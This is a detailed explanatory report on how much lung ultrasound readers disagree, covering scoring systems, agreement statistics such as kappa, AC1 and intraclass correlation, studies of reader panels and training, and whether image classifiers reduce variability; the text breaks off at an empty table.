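# Variability between readers of lung ultrasound, and whether automated classifiers can reduce it

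## What lung ultrasound shows and how agreement between readers is measured

Lung ultrasound, which the treating clinician usually performs at the bedside, shows the surface of the lung and the artefacts that appear below it. Doctors in emergency departments and intensive care units use it to look for fluid, pneumonia and collapsed lung without exposing the patient to radiation or moving them to a scanner. The operator, who holds the probe, records a clip of a few seconds from each of several positions on the chest. A reader, who may be the same person, then interprets the clips.

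Readers often describe the same clip differently, especially when the findings are mild or intermediate. Research groups and companies have responded by building classifiers, programs that assign a clip to a category such as "B-lines present". Most of these programs were trained on human readers' answers, which raises the questions of what exactly they make more consistent and whether the consistent answer is correct.

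### What the image contains

An ultrasound probe sends short pulses of sound into the body, and the machine builds a picture from the echoes. Echoes arise where neighbouring materials differ in acoustic impedance, the resistance a material offers to sound. Soft tissue and air differ so much that the boundary between them reflects most of the sound. This is why doctors long expected nothing useful from ultrasound of the lung, as Beshara, Bittner and colleagues (2024) recount in *Nuts and bolts of lung ultrasound*. Ribs also block the beam, so the operator aims it between two of them. In a healthy lung, the beam reaches only the lung's surface.

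That surface appears as a bright horizontal line, the pleural line, which slides back and forth as the patient breathes. Below it, a healthy lung shows A-lines, which are repeated copies of the pleural line. They form because some of the sound returning from the pleural line bounces off the probe, travels down again and comes back late. The machine converts delay into depth, so it draws one copy at twice the true depth, another at three times, and so on. If the pleural line is 2.5 cm under the skin, the A-lines lie at about 5 and 7.5 cm. A-lines indicate only that there is air beneath the probe. A pneumothorax, where air has escaped between the lung and the chest wall, also produces them, but the pleural line doesn't slide.

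B-lines are bright vertical artefacts that start at the pleural line and run to the bottom of the screen. They appear when fluid or thickened tissue replaces some of the air just under the lung surface. According to Demi, Wolfram and colleagues (2022), in *New International Guidelines and Consensus on the Use of Lung Ultrasound*, the leading explanation is that a well-aerated lung surface reflects sound like a mirror, and losing air opens small gaps in that mirror. Sound enters through the gaps, bounces between the remaining air spaces and leaks back over a longer time, and the machine draws the late echoes as a stripe. One or two B-lines are common in healthy people. As the lung loses more air, they multiply and merge, and doctors then call them confluent or coalescent B-lines, or "white lung". Once the air has gone completely, the beam passes into the lung and the screen shows actual tissue,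 with a texture like liver. This is consolidation, which is typical of pneumonia and collapsed lung.

Apart from consolidation, a reader mostly interprets artefacts, and their definitions leave room for judgement. The first international consensus, in 2012, described B-lines as "laser-like" artefacts that reach the bottom of the screen "without fading". Demi and colleagues object that neither phrase corresponds to a measurement, and that a line that reaches the bottom at one depth setting may stop short at another. They recommend treating a B-line count as only semi-quantitative.

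Yet clinicians base decisions on fairly sharp cutoffs in such counts. *Effects of point-of-care ultrasonography on clinical decisions for suspected hypervolemia* (2026), a study of patients who might have too much fluid, treated a region as positive at three or more B-lines, and took positive regions or fluid around the lung on both sides of the chest as compatible with congestion. A doctor who finds congestion may give diuretics or stop an infusion, so the difference between two and three B-lines can affect treatment. Nazarian, Sinnige and colleagues (2025) report in *Advances in bedside imaging* that in patients coming off a ventilator, a rise of six or more B-lines during a trial of unassisted breathing points to fluid building up in the lungs. The pooled studies they list support the use of ultrasound, which detected 95% of pneumonias, compared with 77% for chest X-ray.

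### Two ways of grading the same clip

To compare patients or follow one over time, readers grade each clip from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) and add up the grades. The total, called the lung ultrasound score, ranges from 0 to 36 with 12 chest positions and from 0 to 42 with 14. Several sets of scoring rules exist, and two are most relevant to this report.

The older one is based on how many B-lines there are and whether they merge. *Point-of-care lung ultrasound in COVID-19 patients* (Lerchbaumer, Lauryn and colleagues, 2021) used it in a Berlin intensive care unit. Soldati and colleagues proposed the other for COVID-19. It is based first on whether the pleural line is broken, and then on how much of the line the artefacts affect. The wording in the table's right-hand column follows *Evaluating deep learning approaches for AI-assisted lung ultrasound diagnosis* (Muñoz, Han and colleagues, 2025),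 which tested two automated scoring methods against it.

| Grade | B-line version | Pleural-line version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A-lines, at most two B-lines | Continuous pleural line, A-lines |
| 1 | Several separate B-lines | Vertical artefacts, pleural line unbroken |
| 2 | Several merged B-lines | Broken pleural line, vertical artefacts on less than 50% of it; consolidated areas possible |
| 3 | Consolidation | Wide vertical artefacts on more than 50% of the pleural line, with or without extensive consolidation |

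A clip in which merged B-lines cover four fifths of the pleural line, with no consolidation, scores 2 under the B-line version, because only consolidation scores 3. It scores 3 under the pleural-line version, because the artefacts affect more than half the line. If all 12 positions in a patient looked like this, two readers using different versions would report totals of 24 and 36 while agreeing about everything on the screen.

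A fixed correction cannot convert one score into the other, because the two versions can also rank clips in opposite orders. A small consolidation under a short break in the pleural line, with little else around it, scores 3 under the B-line version and 2 under the pleural-line version. The clip with widespread merged B-lines scores 2 under the B-line version and 3 under the pleural-line version.

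Maggi, De Fazio and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 Lung Ultrasound Scores and Lessons from the Pandemic*, describe nine scoring systems, including a "quantitative" one that also uses a 50% threshold but places it between grades 1 and 2. Their summary of the Soldati score gives no percentage and defines grade 3 as a dense and widely extended white lung. The Italian LESSON study, *Lung ultrasound among Expert operator'S* (2024), gives a score of 3 only to consolidations at least 10 mm long at the pleura. Comparing kappas or total scores between studies therefore requires knowing each study's scoring rules.

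*Updated PoCLUS guidance refines bedside lung assessment* (2026), a trade-press account of new international recommendations, reports that the experts consider summed scores most reliable for tracking change, while fixed cut-offs for prognosis or treatment response still vary. For tracking change, consistent grading matters even more than the exact number, because a fall from 18 to 14 between Monday and Thursday means little if a different doctor who tends to grade lower read the second scan.

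### Where variation enters, and why agreement is not accuracy

Two doctors who examine the same patient can disagree because they record different clips or because they read the same clip differently. Their clips may differ because they held the probe at different angles, chose different spots or set the machine differently. To separate reading from recording, Lerchbaumer and colleagues had a single experienced radiologist record all the clips, which ten observers then graded through a website. This design isolates differences in reading but leaves out differences in recording, which are present on every ward. Demi and colleagues cite experiments in which the same point on the lung surface showed several vertical artefacts or none, depending on the frequency of the sound. A program that reads stored clips cannot detect a B-line that the operator's settings kept from appearing on the screen.

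For reading alone, studies report inter-reader agreement, which compares different readers on the same clip, and intra-reader agreement, which compares one reader's answers on two or more occasions. Both measure how reproducible an answer is, not whether it is correct.

Two readers can agree often and still be inaccurate. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question about 100 clips and agree on 90. On each of the other 10, exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 5%, if they are wrong whenever they agree, to 95%, if they are right whenever they agree. Nobody expects trained doctors to score near 5%, but shared errors are quite plausible. For example, two readers can both see B-lines on both sides and conclude that the heart is failing when the patient actually has scarred lungs.

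The reference standard, which is the answer researchers treat as correct, also depends on the question. A computed tomography (CT) scan, a laboratory test or the later course of the illness can provide evidence of whether a patient has fluid in the lungs. B-lines, however, are artefacts with a loosely worded definition, and there may be no better authority than experienced readers on whether a clip contains two or three of them. Lerchbaumer and colleagues used the grades of two senior radiologists who assessed the clips together. That is a sensible reference standard for a question about images, but a high score against it still measures agreement with readers.

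### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of clips on which two readers give the same answer. Its weakness is that readers sometimes agree by luck, and do so more often when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reader gave the same number of each answer but assigned them to the clips at random. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance level.

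The result depends strongly on the mix of patients. In an invented example, two readers at each of two hospitals sort 100 clips into normal and abnormal. At both hospitals they agree on 90 clips, and each reader calls abnormal five of the 10 clips they disagree on. Each reader at the first hospital calls half the clips abnormal, while each reader at the second calls only a tenth abnormal.

| | Half abnormal | A tenth abnormal |
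|---|---|---|
| Both readers answer "abnormal" | 45 | 5 |
| Both readers answer "normal" | 45 | 85 |
| The readers differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement in Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In the first hospital, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the second, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

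Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in lung ultrasound data. *Self-administered at-home lung ultrasound with remote guidance in patients without clinical training* (Elmi, Sadri and colleagues, 2024) reports both raw agreement and kappa for ten zones of the chest. In two of the zones raw agreement was 0.99, yet kappa was 0.89 in one and 0.49 in the other. In a third zone agreement was perfect and kappa was undefined. Kappa is undefined when every answer falls into one category, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides by zero.

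One response is to change the chance term. The statistician Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1 keeps the form of kappa but computes chance agreement as

Pₑ = [π₁(1 − π₁) + … + π_Q(1 − π_Q)] / (Q − 1)

where Q is the number of categories and each π is the share of all answers, from all readers together, that fall into that category. With two categories this can never exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one answer comes to dominate. In the second hospital it is 0.18, and AC1 comes out at 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.88. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) recommends AC1 or a similar measure once one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases.

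That advice deserves some caution. Of the 15 clips that at least one reader in the second hospital called abnormal, both readers called only five abnormal. If the purpose of the scan is to find abnormal lungs, these readers are not doing well, and kappa's 0.44 reflects that better than AC1's 0.88, which is high mostly because of the 85 easy normal clips. Both coefficients are valid, but they make different assumptions about chance agreement. People reading the literature are therefore best served by the full table of answers, or at least by raw agreement and the share of abnormal clips alongside the coefficient.

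A kappa from one study is not comparable with an AC1 from another, because the two statistics can differ even on the same ratings. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), a psychiatric study, computed both on the same diagnoses and reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of raters. On the Landis and Koch scale, which most of the lung ultrasound papers use, the first is "moderate" and the second "substantial". The scale runs from slight (up to 0.20) through fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60) and substantial (up to 0.80) to almost perfect. Landis and Koch made it for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) considers it inappropriate for AC1.

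Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two readers. For larger panels, researchers use Fleiss' kappa, which has the same form but is based on observed agreement over all pairs of readers. If seven of ten readers grade a clip 1 and three grade it 2, 21 pairs agree on grade 1 and three agree on grade 2, so agreement on that clip is 24 out of 45 pairs, or 0.53. The average over all clips is Pₒ. To get chance agreement, researchers square each grade's share of all the panel's ratings and add the squares. They can also compute kappa for one grade against all the others to see which grades readers agree on least.

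So far a disagreement between 0 and 3 has counted the same as one between 1 and 2. On an ordered scale that seems harsh, and weighted kappa deals with it by attaching a penalty to each disagreement:

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Muñoz and colleagues use quadratic weights, which make the penalty the square of the distance between grades: 1 for neighbouring grades, 4 for two grades apart and 9 for three. Suppose two readers each spread 100 clips evenly over the four grades, agree on 60 and differ by one grade on the other 40. Ordinary kappa is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.47, which is labelled "moderate". The average observed penalty is 0.4 and the average penalty expected by chance is 2.5, so weighted kappa for the same answers is 1 − 0.4 / 2.5, or 0.84, which is labelled "almost perfect".

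Weighted kappa is higher because all 40 of the readers' disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Random grading would produce many differences of two or three grades, which the quadratic weighting penalises much more heavily. If the disagreements had been distributed as chance would predict, weighted kappa would have stayed at 0.47. Most disagreements in lung ultrasound are between neighbouring grades, so weighted values tend to look good and can hide the trouble with intermediate grades that makes people want a classifier.

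Studies usually measure agreement on numbers, such as a B-line count or a total score, with the intraclass correlation. In its common form, this is the variance between patients divided by the total variance, which also includes systematic differences between readers and leftover noise. If true differences between patients contribute a variance of 40, readers 5 and noise 5, the intraclass correlation is 40/50, or 0.80. Some studies use a version that leaves out the readers' share, so a doctor who always counts two B-lines too many does not lower the result. The intraclass correlation also has a form of the prevalence problem, because it depends on how much patients differ. If the same readers work in a ward where the variance between patients is only 10, it falls to 10/20, or 0.50, although the readers are as careful as before.

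### How a classifier learns from readers

Most of the classifiers in this field are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Researchers collect clips or single images and give each a label, which usually comes from a human reader. The network is a long chain of calculations with adjustable numbers that converts an image's brightness values into a probability for each category. A formula called the loss measures how far these probabilities are from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce it. After many thousands of repetitions, the network's answers resemble the labels. The procedure uses only the images and their labels, with no separate information about the patient's lung. If readers gave similar clips different labels, the network's output will either fall somewhere in between or follow whoever labelled the most clips.

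After training, a neural network's weights normally stay fixed, so it gives the same answer every time it receives the same clip. In this narrow sense, its intra-reader agreement is perfect, which no doctor can match. This doesn't show that its answers are correct, since a program that answered "normal" to every clip would have perfect agreement too. The network may well give a different answer for a second clip from the same spot, recorded a minute later at a slightly different angle.

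Researchers then test the classifier against a reference standard on clips it has not seen. The training and test clips have to come from different patients, because two images of one patient's chest can be nearly identical, and a network trained on one has an unfair advantage with the other. Demi and colleagues note that how researchers split their data has had a critical effect on reported accuracy, and that many papers do not describe the split. External validation is stricter and uses patients, hospitals or scanners that were not used in training. Even with external validation, if the same experts supplied both the training labels and the reference standard, a high score shows that the classifier grades new patients' clips as those experts do, but not whether the experts were right about the lungs.

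## Panels of doctors reading the same clips

Researchers study disagreement in reading alone by showing a panel of doctors the same recorded clips and comparing their answers. Kappa values from these panels range from about 0.2 to above 0.9, depending on the finding, the clips, the readers and the statistic. Most of the low values are for B-lines and the middle grades of the lung ultrasound score.

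### Ten readers in Berlin

In May 2020, Lerchbaumer and colleagues recorded 144 ten-second clips from 13 patients in an intensive care unit that treated only COVID-19. A radiologist who wasn't on the panel picked 100 clips with adequate image quality. The ten readers were four intensive care doctors, three emergency doctors and three physiologists who knew lung ultrasound from experiments on rodents. Each had performed more than 100 lung ultrasound examinations. The researchers held no training session beforehand because they wanted to imitate routine work.

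Each reader saw every clip four times in random order, for 400 viewings per reader. Readers could replay a clip as often as they liked, but could not return to it after submitting an answer. They ticked findings on a fixed list and separately graded each clip from 0 to 3 under the B-line version of the score. The list included air bronchograms, which are branching airways visible inside consolidated lung.

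The table's kappas between readers come from the fourth viewing, and its clip counts from the two senior radiologists who supplied the reference standard.

| Finding | Clips out of 100 | Kappa between readers | Median kappa within one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score | | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Grade 0 | 28 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Grade 1 | 20 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Grade 2 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Grade 3 | 14 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
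| No abnormality | 15 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Thickened or broken pleural line | 56 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Single B-lines (fewer than four) | 33 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Confluent B-lines (four or more) | 42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Consolidation just under the pleura | 22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Air bronchogram | 14 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

A kappa of 0.27 for grade 1 means that when one reader gave a clip that grade, a second reader had about a 42% chance of giving it too. This assumes that the panel used grade 1 about as often as the radiologists, who gave it to 20 of the 100 clips. The chance is p + κ(1 − p), where p is the grade's share of all the panel's answers, so for grade 1 it is 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.8. The same calculation gives about 65% for grade 3.

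Consolidation looks like solid tissue and is hard to mistake for a B-line. Readers have to count B-lines, which come and go as the patient breathes. The list also put three B-lines and four in different categories, so two readers whose counts differed by one could classify the same clip differently.

### Readers who disagree with themselves

The last column of the table shows that readers often changed their answer when they saw the same clip again. The finding may have been borderline, the reader may have been paying less attention, or the reader's standard may have shifted during 400 viewings.

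The two sets of kappas suggest that roughly 63% of the disagreement between readers is variation that each reader would show alone. Subtracting kappa from 1 gives disagreement as a share of what chance would produce. For the whole score, this is 0.37 when a reader is paired with themselves and 0.59 when two readers are paired, and 0.37/0.59 is about 63%. The rest would come from readers' lasting habits, such as a readiness to call B-lines confluent. The estimate is crude, since the chance terms in the two kappas are not identical and one figure is a median over readers. But it suggests that even ten readers with exactly the same habits would have reached a kappa of only about 0.63.

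Averaging several readings by the same doctor reduces the variation between viewings, and a program with fixed weights has no such variation. But removing lasting differences in how doctors read clips requires choosing whose habits become the standard.

In a Belgian study of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, *Lung Ultrasound for the Detection of Radiologic Progression of Interstitial Lung Abnormalities*, Vermant, Van Ballaer and colleagues (2026) had two trained examiners count the B-lines in 110 three-second clips. Both examiners agreed with their own earlier answers more closely on whether there were any B-lines (kappas of 0.98 and 0.94) than on the exact number (0.87 and 0.73).

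### Differences between specialties

In Berlin the intensive care doctors took a median of 20 seconds per clip, the emergency doctors 23 and the physiologists 35. The intensive care doctors called B-lines confluent less often than the other two groups, so their readings were closer to the radiologists'. They also reported a thickened pleural line less often. Lerchbaumer and colleagues suggest that intensive care doctors see more patients with severe lung failure and fluid from heart disease, so they know what those B-lines look like. The researchers also suspect that doctors pay little attention to the pleural line because it rarely changes treatment.

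Readers viewed the clips four times without feedback, with mixed effects on agreement. Agreement rose for air bronchograms and consolidations, especially because the physiologists moved towards the radiologists' answers. It fell for single B-lines. The emergency doctors and physiologists leaned towards "confluent" from the start and did so more strongly with each viewing, which widened the differences between the groups. Practice without feedback seems to have helped with findings that have a distinctive shape.

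Lerchbaumer and colleagues conclude that readers need some experience with lung ultrasound but no particular clinical background, although the B-line results fit that conclusion poorly. But each group had only three or four members, so one reader's strong habit could be mistaken for a difference between specialties.

### Panels in Spain and the United States

Herraiz and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Variability in the Evaluation of Lung Ultrasound in Videos*, recruited a larger and more varied panel of 33 physicians from 29 Spanish healthcare centres. About half worked in internal medicine, and all had more than three years' experience. They graded 480 three-second clips from 20 patients with COVID-19, none of whom needed intensive care. Like the Berlin readers, the physicians had no joint session beforehand, and they received no definitions of the findings.

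Kappa was 0.74 for normal clips, 0.36 for separate B-lines, 0.26 for confluent B-lines on less than half of the pleural line (grade 2), and 0.50 for the most severe grade, which included more extensive B-lines, consolidation and fluid around the lung. As in Berlin, the readers agreed most at the two ends of the scale, but agreement was lowest for grade 2 in Spain and for grade 1 in Berlin. A plausible reason is that readers giving a 2 under the Spanish rules had to decide both that the B-lines had merged and that they covered less than half of the line, so they could disagree on either point.

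The better agreement on normal clips is probably due partly to the choice of patients. Herraiz and colleagues chose half of them for their low total scores, 1 to 7 out of 36, so many of these patients' clips must have shown clean A-lines. The physicians also read all 24 clips from one patient before going on to the next, whereas the Berlin readers saw theirs shuffled. After ten normal clips from a patient, a reader may well expect the eleventh to be normal too.

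Individual physicians' overall kappas with their peers ranged from 0.45 to 0.78, a spread that the panel average does not show. The sonographer who had recorded the clips read them again nine months later and reached a kappa of 0.68 with the original bedside assessment. That figure reflects both the sonographer's own inconsistency and the difference between reading clips and scanning at the bedside, where the sonographer could move the probe and see the patient.

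Kumar and colleagues tested nine physicians in the United States, also on patients with COVID-19, after a one-hour meeting to calibrate their reading. According to Lerchbaumer and colleagues, these physicians agreed better than the Berlin panel on B-lines, about equally well on pleural thickening and less well on consolidations. Lerchbaumer and colleagues credit the calibration session for the B-line result. They may be right, but the session evidently did not help as much with consolidations. Herraiz and colleagues, whose panel agreed only moderately well on the grade that included consolidations, point out that several definitions of consolidation are in use and that their patients had few consolidations, mostly small ones.

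### Twenty experts and a kappa of 0.87

The results of the LESSON study, *Lung ultrasound among Expert operator'S*, were far more favourable. Boero and colleagues invited 25 well-known specialists, each with at least ten years of daily practice and a record of teaching or research in lung ultrasound, and 20 of them completed the test. The test used 25 clips from 21 patients, recorded on five machines. Two of the researchers graded the clips in advance, and a third settled disagreements. The team chose clips so that the four grades appeared almost equally often, and deliberately included borderline ones, with exactly three B-lines or with B-lines over nearly half of the pleural line.

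The quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.87. All 20 experts gave the same grade on six clips, and at least 17 agreed on another seven. They were more divided on the remaining 12, and on one clip they split 11 to 9 between grades 1 and 0. The experts gave the pre-assigned grade 91% of the time for grade 0 and 88% for grade 3, but only 73% for grade 2 and 58% for grade 1. These experts teach the method, and they had the same difficulty with the middle of the scale as the panels in Berlin and Spain.

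Boero and colleagues scaled each expert's total over the 25 clips to the 0–36 range of a 12-position examination. The scaled totals had a mean of 15.3 and a standard deviation of 1.6, about 10% of the mean. Because two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases, the researchers propose a tolerance of 20% either side of a measured score, so a recorded 10 would mean a true score between 8 and 12. They add that published cutoffs for decisions such as admission to intensive care, many of them between 12 and 17, may differ partly because of this uncertainty.

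A stated tolerance is more useful on a medical chart than a number alone, but 20% is probably too small. Random errors partly cancel over 25 clips, but they cancel less over the 12 clips of a real examination. If the experts' errors were entirely random, the standard deviation for 12 clips would be 1.6 × √(25/12), or 2.3, and the tolerance would be 30%. If the errors came entirely from lasting habits, the tolerance would stay at 20%. The Berlin data suggest that both kinds of error occur.

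A fixed percentage also doesn't account for where the errors arise. One patient can have a total of 12 from grade 1 at all twelve positions, and another from four consolidated positions and eight normal ones. Experts would often disagree about the first patient and rarely about the second.

The researchers' pre-assigned grades correspond to a "true" score of 17.3 on the 36-point scale. This is two points above the experts' mean, largely because most experts gave four of the clips a grade lower than the researchers had. The 20% describes only how much the experts differed from one another and does not include this gap.

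Judging change requires an even wider tolerance when a different doctor reads the second scan. The difference between two experts' totals has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.6, or about 2.3 points, so differences of up to 4.4 points are within the normal variation between readers.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between 0.41 in Berlin and 0.87 in LESSON is due to the statistic, since only LESSON used quadratic weights. LESSON's published counts allow a rough estimate of its unweighted kappa. Of the experts' 500 answers, 413 matched the most common answer for the clip, 82 were one grade away and five were two grades away. Two experts picked at random would therefore have given the same grade about 74% of the time. With four grades in nearly equal numbers, chance agreement is about 25%, so unweighted kappa is roughly (0.74 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.65. On this estimate, the weighting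 accounts for about half of the gap.

Studies that applied several statistics to the same readers and clips show how large this effect can be. In a 2022 Budapest study by Orosz, Gyombolai and colleagues, *Reliability and clinical correlations of semi-quantitative lung ultrasound on BLUE points*, four intensive care specialists, each with at least seven years' experience, graded clips from ventilated patients with COVID-19. Kappa for single clips was 0.56 when the grade depended on whether B-lines had merged, and 0.48 when it depended on how much of the pleural line was affected. The researchers also added up each patient's grades from six positions, and the intraclass correlation of these totals was between 0.79 and 0.93. In the Belgian study, the two examiners' exact B-line counts had a kappa of 0.69 and an intraclass correlation of 0.98. So readers can rank patients reliably while often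 disagreeing about a single clip, which is reassuring for research on groups but less so when a diagnosis depends on one region.

Agreement also depends on what readers are asked to judge. In *Lung ultrasound and mortality in a cardiogenic shock population*, Tavazzi, Colombo and colleagues (2025) studied patients in Italian hospitals whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood. The clinicians who had scanned the patients read 30 examinations in two ways. The intraclass correlation was 0.49 when they counted B-lines and 0.89 when they only judged whether B-lines filled less or more than half of the lung field. The higher agreement is more likely due to having only two options than to the 50% boundary itself, which did badly in Spain and slightly worse than merging in Budapest. Most of the Italian patients were also severely congested (69% had B-lines over at least half the field), which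 makes B-lines hard to count but makes it easy to tell whether they fill more than half of the field.

Case mix explains almost none of the gap between Berlin and LESSON. The Berlin radiologists found all four grades in reasonable numbers, and chance agreement with their mix is 0.28, compared with 0.25 in LESSON. If two readers agreed on 74% of clips in both places, ordinary kappa would be 0.64 in Berlin and 0.65 in LESSON. Clip length does not explain low agreement any better. Herraiz and colleagues, who used three-second clips, suggest that longer ones might help, but the Berlin clips lasted ten seconds and LESSON's only four to six.

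Borderline clips lower agreement, but agreement was still higher in LESSON, which deliberately included them. Their effect is clearer in research on lung sliding, the movement of the pleural line that is lost in a pneumothorax. The four Budapest specialists reached a kappa of 0.92 for sliding. Prager, Clausdorff Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Interrater Agreement of Physicians Identifying Lung Sliding Artifact on B-Mode And M-Mode*, found an intraclass correlation of 0.44 among 20 physicians at a Canadian hospital system. The Canadian clips came from patients with suspected pneumothorax, and sliding was absent in about half of the clips. In some, it was missing along only part of the pleural line, which the physicians also had to call absent. They recognised 94% of the clips with sliding but only 59% of those without it. A panel that sees mostly normal lungs has to recognise absent sliding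 less often.

*Personalized mechanical ventilation guided by lung ultrasound in patients with ARDS* (2025) reports a trial in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, which also found that errors cluster at the boundaries between categories. Local doctors used the scan to decide whether the disease was confined to parts of the lungs, and set the ventilator accordingly. They differed from a panel of three experts in eight of 68 patients, for a kappa of 0.72. The experts had also disagreed among themselves in six of those eight, so it is rather harsh on the local doctors to call all eight "misclassified".

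LESSON's experts had more experience than the Berlin panel, which probably explains some of the remaining difference. But experience doesn't reliably produce agreement. The Budapest specialists were highly experienced, and in *Assessment of Point of Care Lung Ultrasound in the Ambulatory Heart Failure* (2026), two experts who read scans from a heart failure clinic reached a Gwet's AC1 of only 0.49 on whether a scan was positive. Prager and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, frequency of use or confidence, although their subgroups were small. In *Lung Ultrasound Score in Neonatal RDS* (2024), 21 doctors scored premature babies' lungs, and a single expert then scored the recordings. Kappa was between 0.89 and 0.93 for the individual lung fields, and the 14 inexperienced doctors matched the expert as closely as the seven experienced ones.

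Shared conventions may matter more to agreement between readers than years of practice. The LESSON experts all taught or researched lung ultrasound, and two of the researchers had picked them personally. The experts received no scoring rules, and Boero and colleagues assumed that they all had the same rules in mind. The Berlin panel came from three fields, including one that works with rodents. No study has tested this explanation by giving the same clips to readers from one school and readers from different schools.

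*Validity of Lung Ultrasound* (2021), a study on an ordinary hospital ward, reports kappas of 0.71 to 0.94 for ultrasound signs and 0.18 to 0.68 for stethoscope sounds. A doctor who gives up ultrasound because readers disagree would probably rely on a less consistent method instead.

### Training readers to agree

Training should help if readers disagree partly because they lack shared standards, and clinical trials have used it on a large scale. The LUST trial, which tested ultrasound-guided treatment in dialysis patients, trained 30 nephrologists and 14 cardiologists entirely over the web. At the end of the training, they estimated the number of B-lines in 47 videos. Their intraclass correlation with the expert trainer averaged 0.81 and exceeded 0.70 for all but five. After further training, those five averaged 0.74.

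In *Quality control of B-lines analysis in stress Echo 2020*, Scali, Ciampi and colleagues (2018) trained and tested 60 cardiologists from 16 countries for an international study of heart ultrasound during stress tests. The cardiologists were experienced in heart ultrasound, but 53 had never worked with B-lines. After a two-hour web course with articles, slides and practice clips, they had to grade at least 18 of 20 test clips correctly on a scale from 0 to 10 to join the study. All 60 passed, 26 at the first attempt, 24 at the second and ten at the third. On the first attempt, the newcomers graded 90% of the clips correctly and the seven with B-line experience 95%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When 20 volunteers repeated the test at least three months later, their scores correlated with the earlier ones at 0.97.

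These are good results for two hours' work, but the test was lenient. An answer within one B-line of the reference counted as correct, so a reader could answer 2 when the reference was 3. Where doctors treat three B-lines as the cutoff for a positive region, that error would make a positive region negative. Readers who failed saw the same 20 clips again in a different order, so some may have passed later partly because they remembered the clips. Scali and colleagues did not test anyone before the course, so the gain from training is unknown. The reference came from two experienced readers at the coordinating laboratory in Pisa. Passing therefore meant agreeing with their readings, which suits a trial that needs uniform data.

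Outside such programmes, the results for B-lines are weaker. In *Lung Ultrasound Reproducibly Outperforms Computed Tomography* (2024), three clinicians scored scans of dialysis patients. They agreed 80% of the time on whether the overall B-line pattern was abnormal (chance-corrected kappa 0.61), but agreed poorly on the exact totals. All three still saw similar downward trends in individual patients as dialysis removed fluid.

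Training also seems to work better for some findings than for others. In *A training plan to implement lung ultrasound for diagnosing pneumonia in children* (2021), nine intensive care doctors took a theoretical and practical course, and the researchers then compared their reports with those of senior radiologists. Kappa was 0.82 for the type of consolidation and 0.67 for its presence, but 0.51 for interstitial syndrome, which is diagnosed from multiple B-lines. The Canadian physicians in the lung sliding study received written definitions and example images before they began, but that was evidently not enough. In *Inter-rater agreement of a newborn calf lung ultrasound scoring system* (2026), fourteen veterinarians reached a weighted kappa of 0.85 after watching a five-minute video. However, they already knew calf ultrasound, and because their kappa was weighted, it is comparable with LESSON's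 rather than Berlin's.

Beginners can learn to agree closely with an expert reading the same recordings. *A Train-the-Trainer Point of Care Ultrasound (POCUS) Program for Pediatric Pneumonia* (Lee, Mir and colleagues, 2025) reports on three community health workers in Karachi who had never used ultrasound. Their two-week training included classes, supervised scans, a 60-clip exam, 100 online cases and 20 scans of their own with feedback. They then examined 231 children with suspected pneumonia. An expert in Toronto who read their recordings agreed with them at a kappa of 0.83.

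A more experienced local colleague also scanned each child separately, and agreement with that person was lower, at 0.66. Lee and colleagues suspect that remote review inflates agreement, because if a health worker's probe misses a consolidation, the expert in Toronto can't see it either, and both call the lung normal. The two examinations led to different conclusions in 36 children. The expert attributed 14 of these differences to the recording, eight because of poor scanning technique and six because a consolidation never appeared on the screen. Another ten came from errors in measuring a consolidation, which had to exceed one centimetre to count as pneumonia.

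## Differences that arise while scanning, and software that guides the probe

Even a perfectly consistent reader, human or machine, can give two different answers for one patient if two operators record different clips, as the lower agreement between separate scans in Karachi suggests.

Suppose that in a hypothetical ward, true differences between patients contribute a variance of 40, differences between readers contribute 5, and differences in recording contribute another 5. If two doctors each scan and read every patient, their intraclass correlation is 40/50, or 0.80. If they read the same clips instead, both see whatever the operator captured or missed. The recording variance then counts as a difference between patients, and the correlation rises to 45/50, or 0.90. A program with fixed weights removes the reader variance but not the recording variance, so its correlation across two separate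 scans is 40/45, or 0.89.

### Probe, depth, position and time

Pivetta, Baldassa and colleagues (2018), in *Sources of Variability in the Detection of B-Lines, Using Lung Ultrasound*, estimated how much several recording choices matter. They enrolled 50 adults with acute breathlessness and suspected heart failure at an emergency department in Turin. Two operators recorded seven-second clips from eight zones of each patient's chest, using two probes and two depth settings. The researchers then trimmed copies of each clip to its first two and first four seconds, giving 96 clips per patient and 4,800 in all.

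Four readers counted the B-lines in every clip and judged whether it showed at least three. Two had performed more than 40 lung examinations. The other two had received 90 minutes of teaching and had performed fewer than ten. The average count was 5.4 per clip, and the table shows how much each factor shifted it.

| Comparison | Average change in B-lines | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
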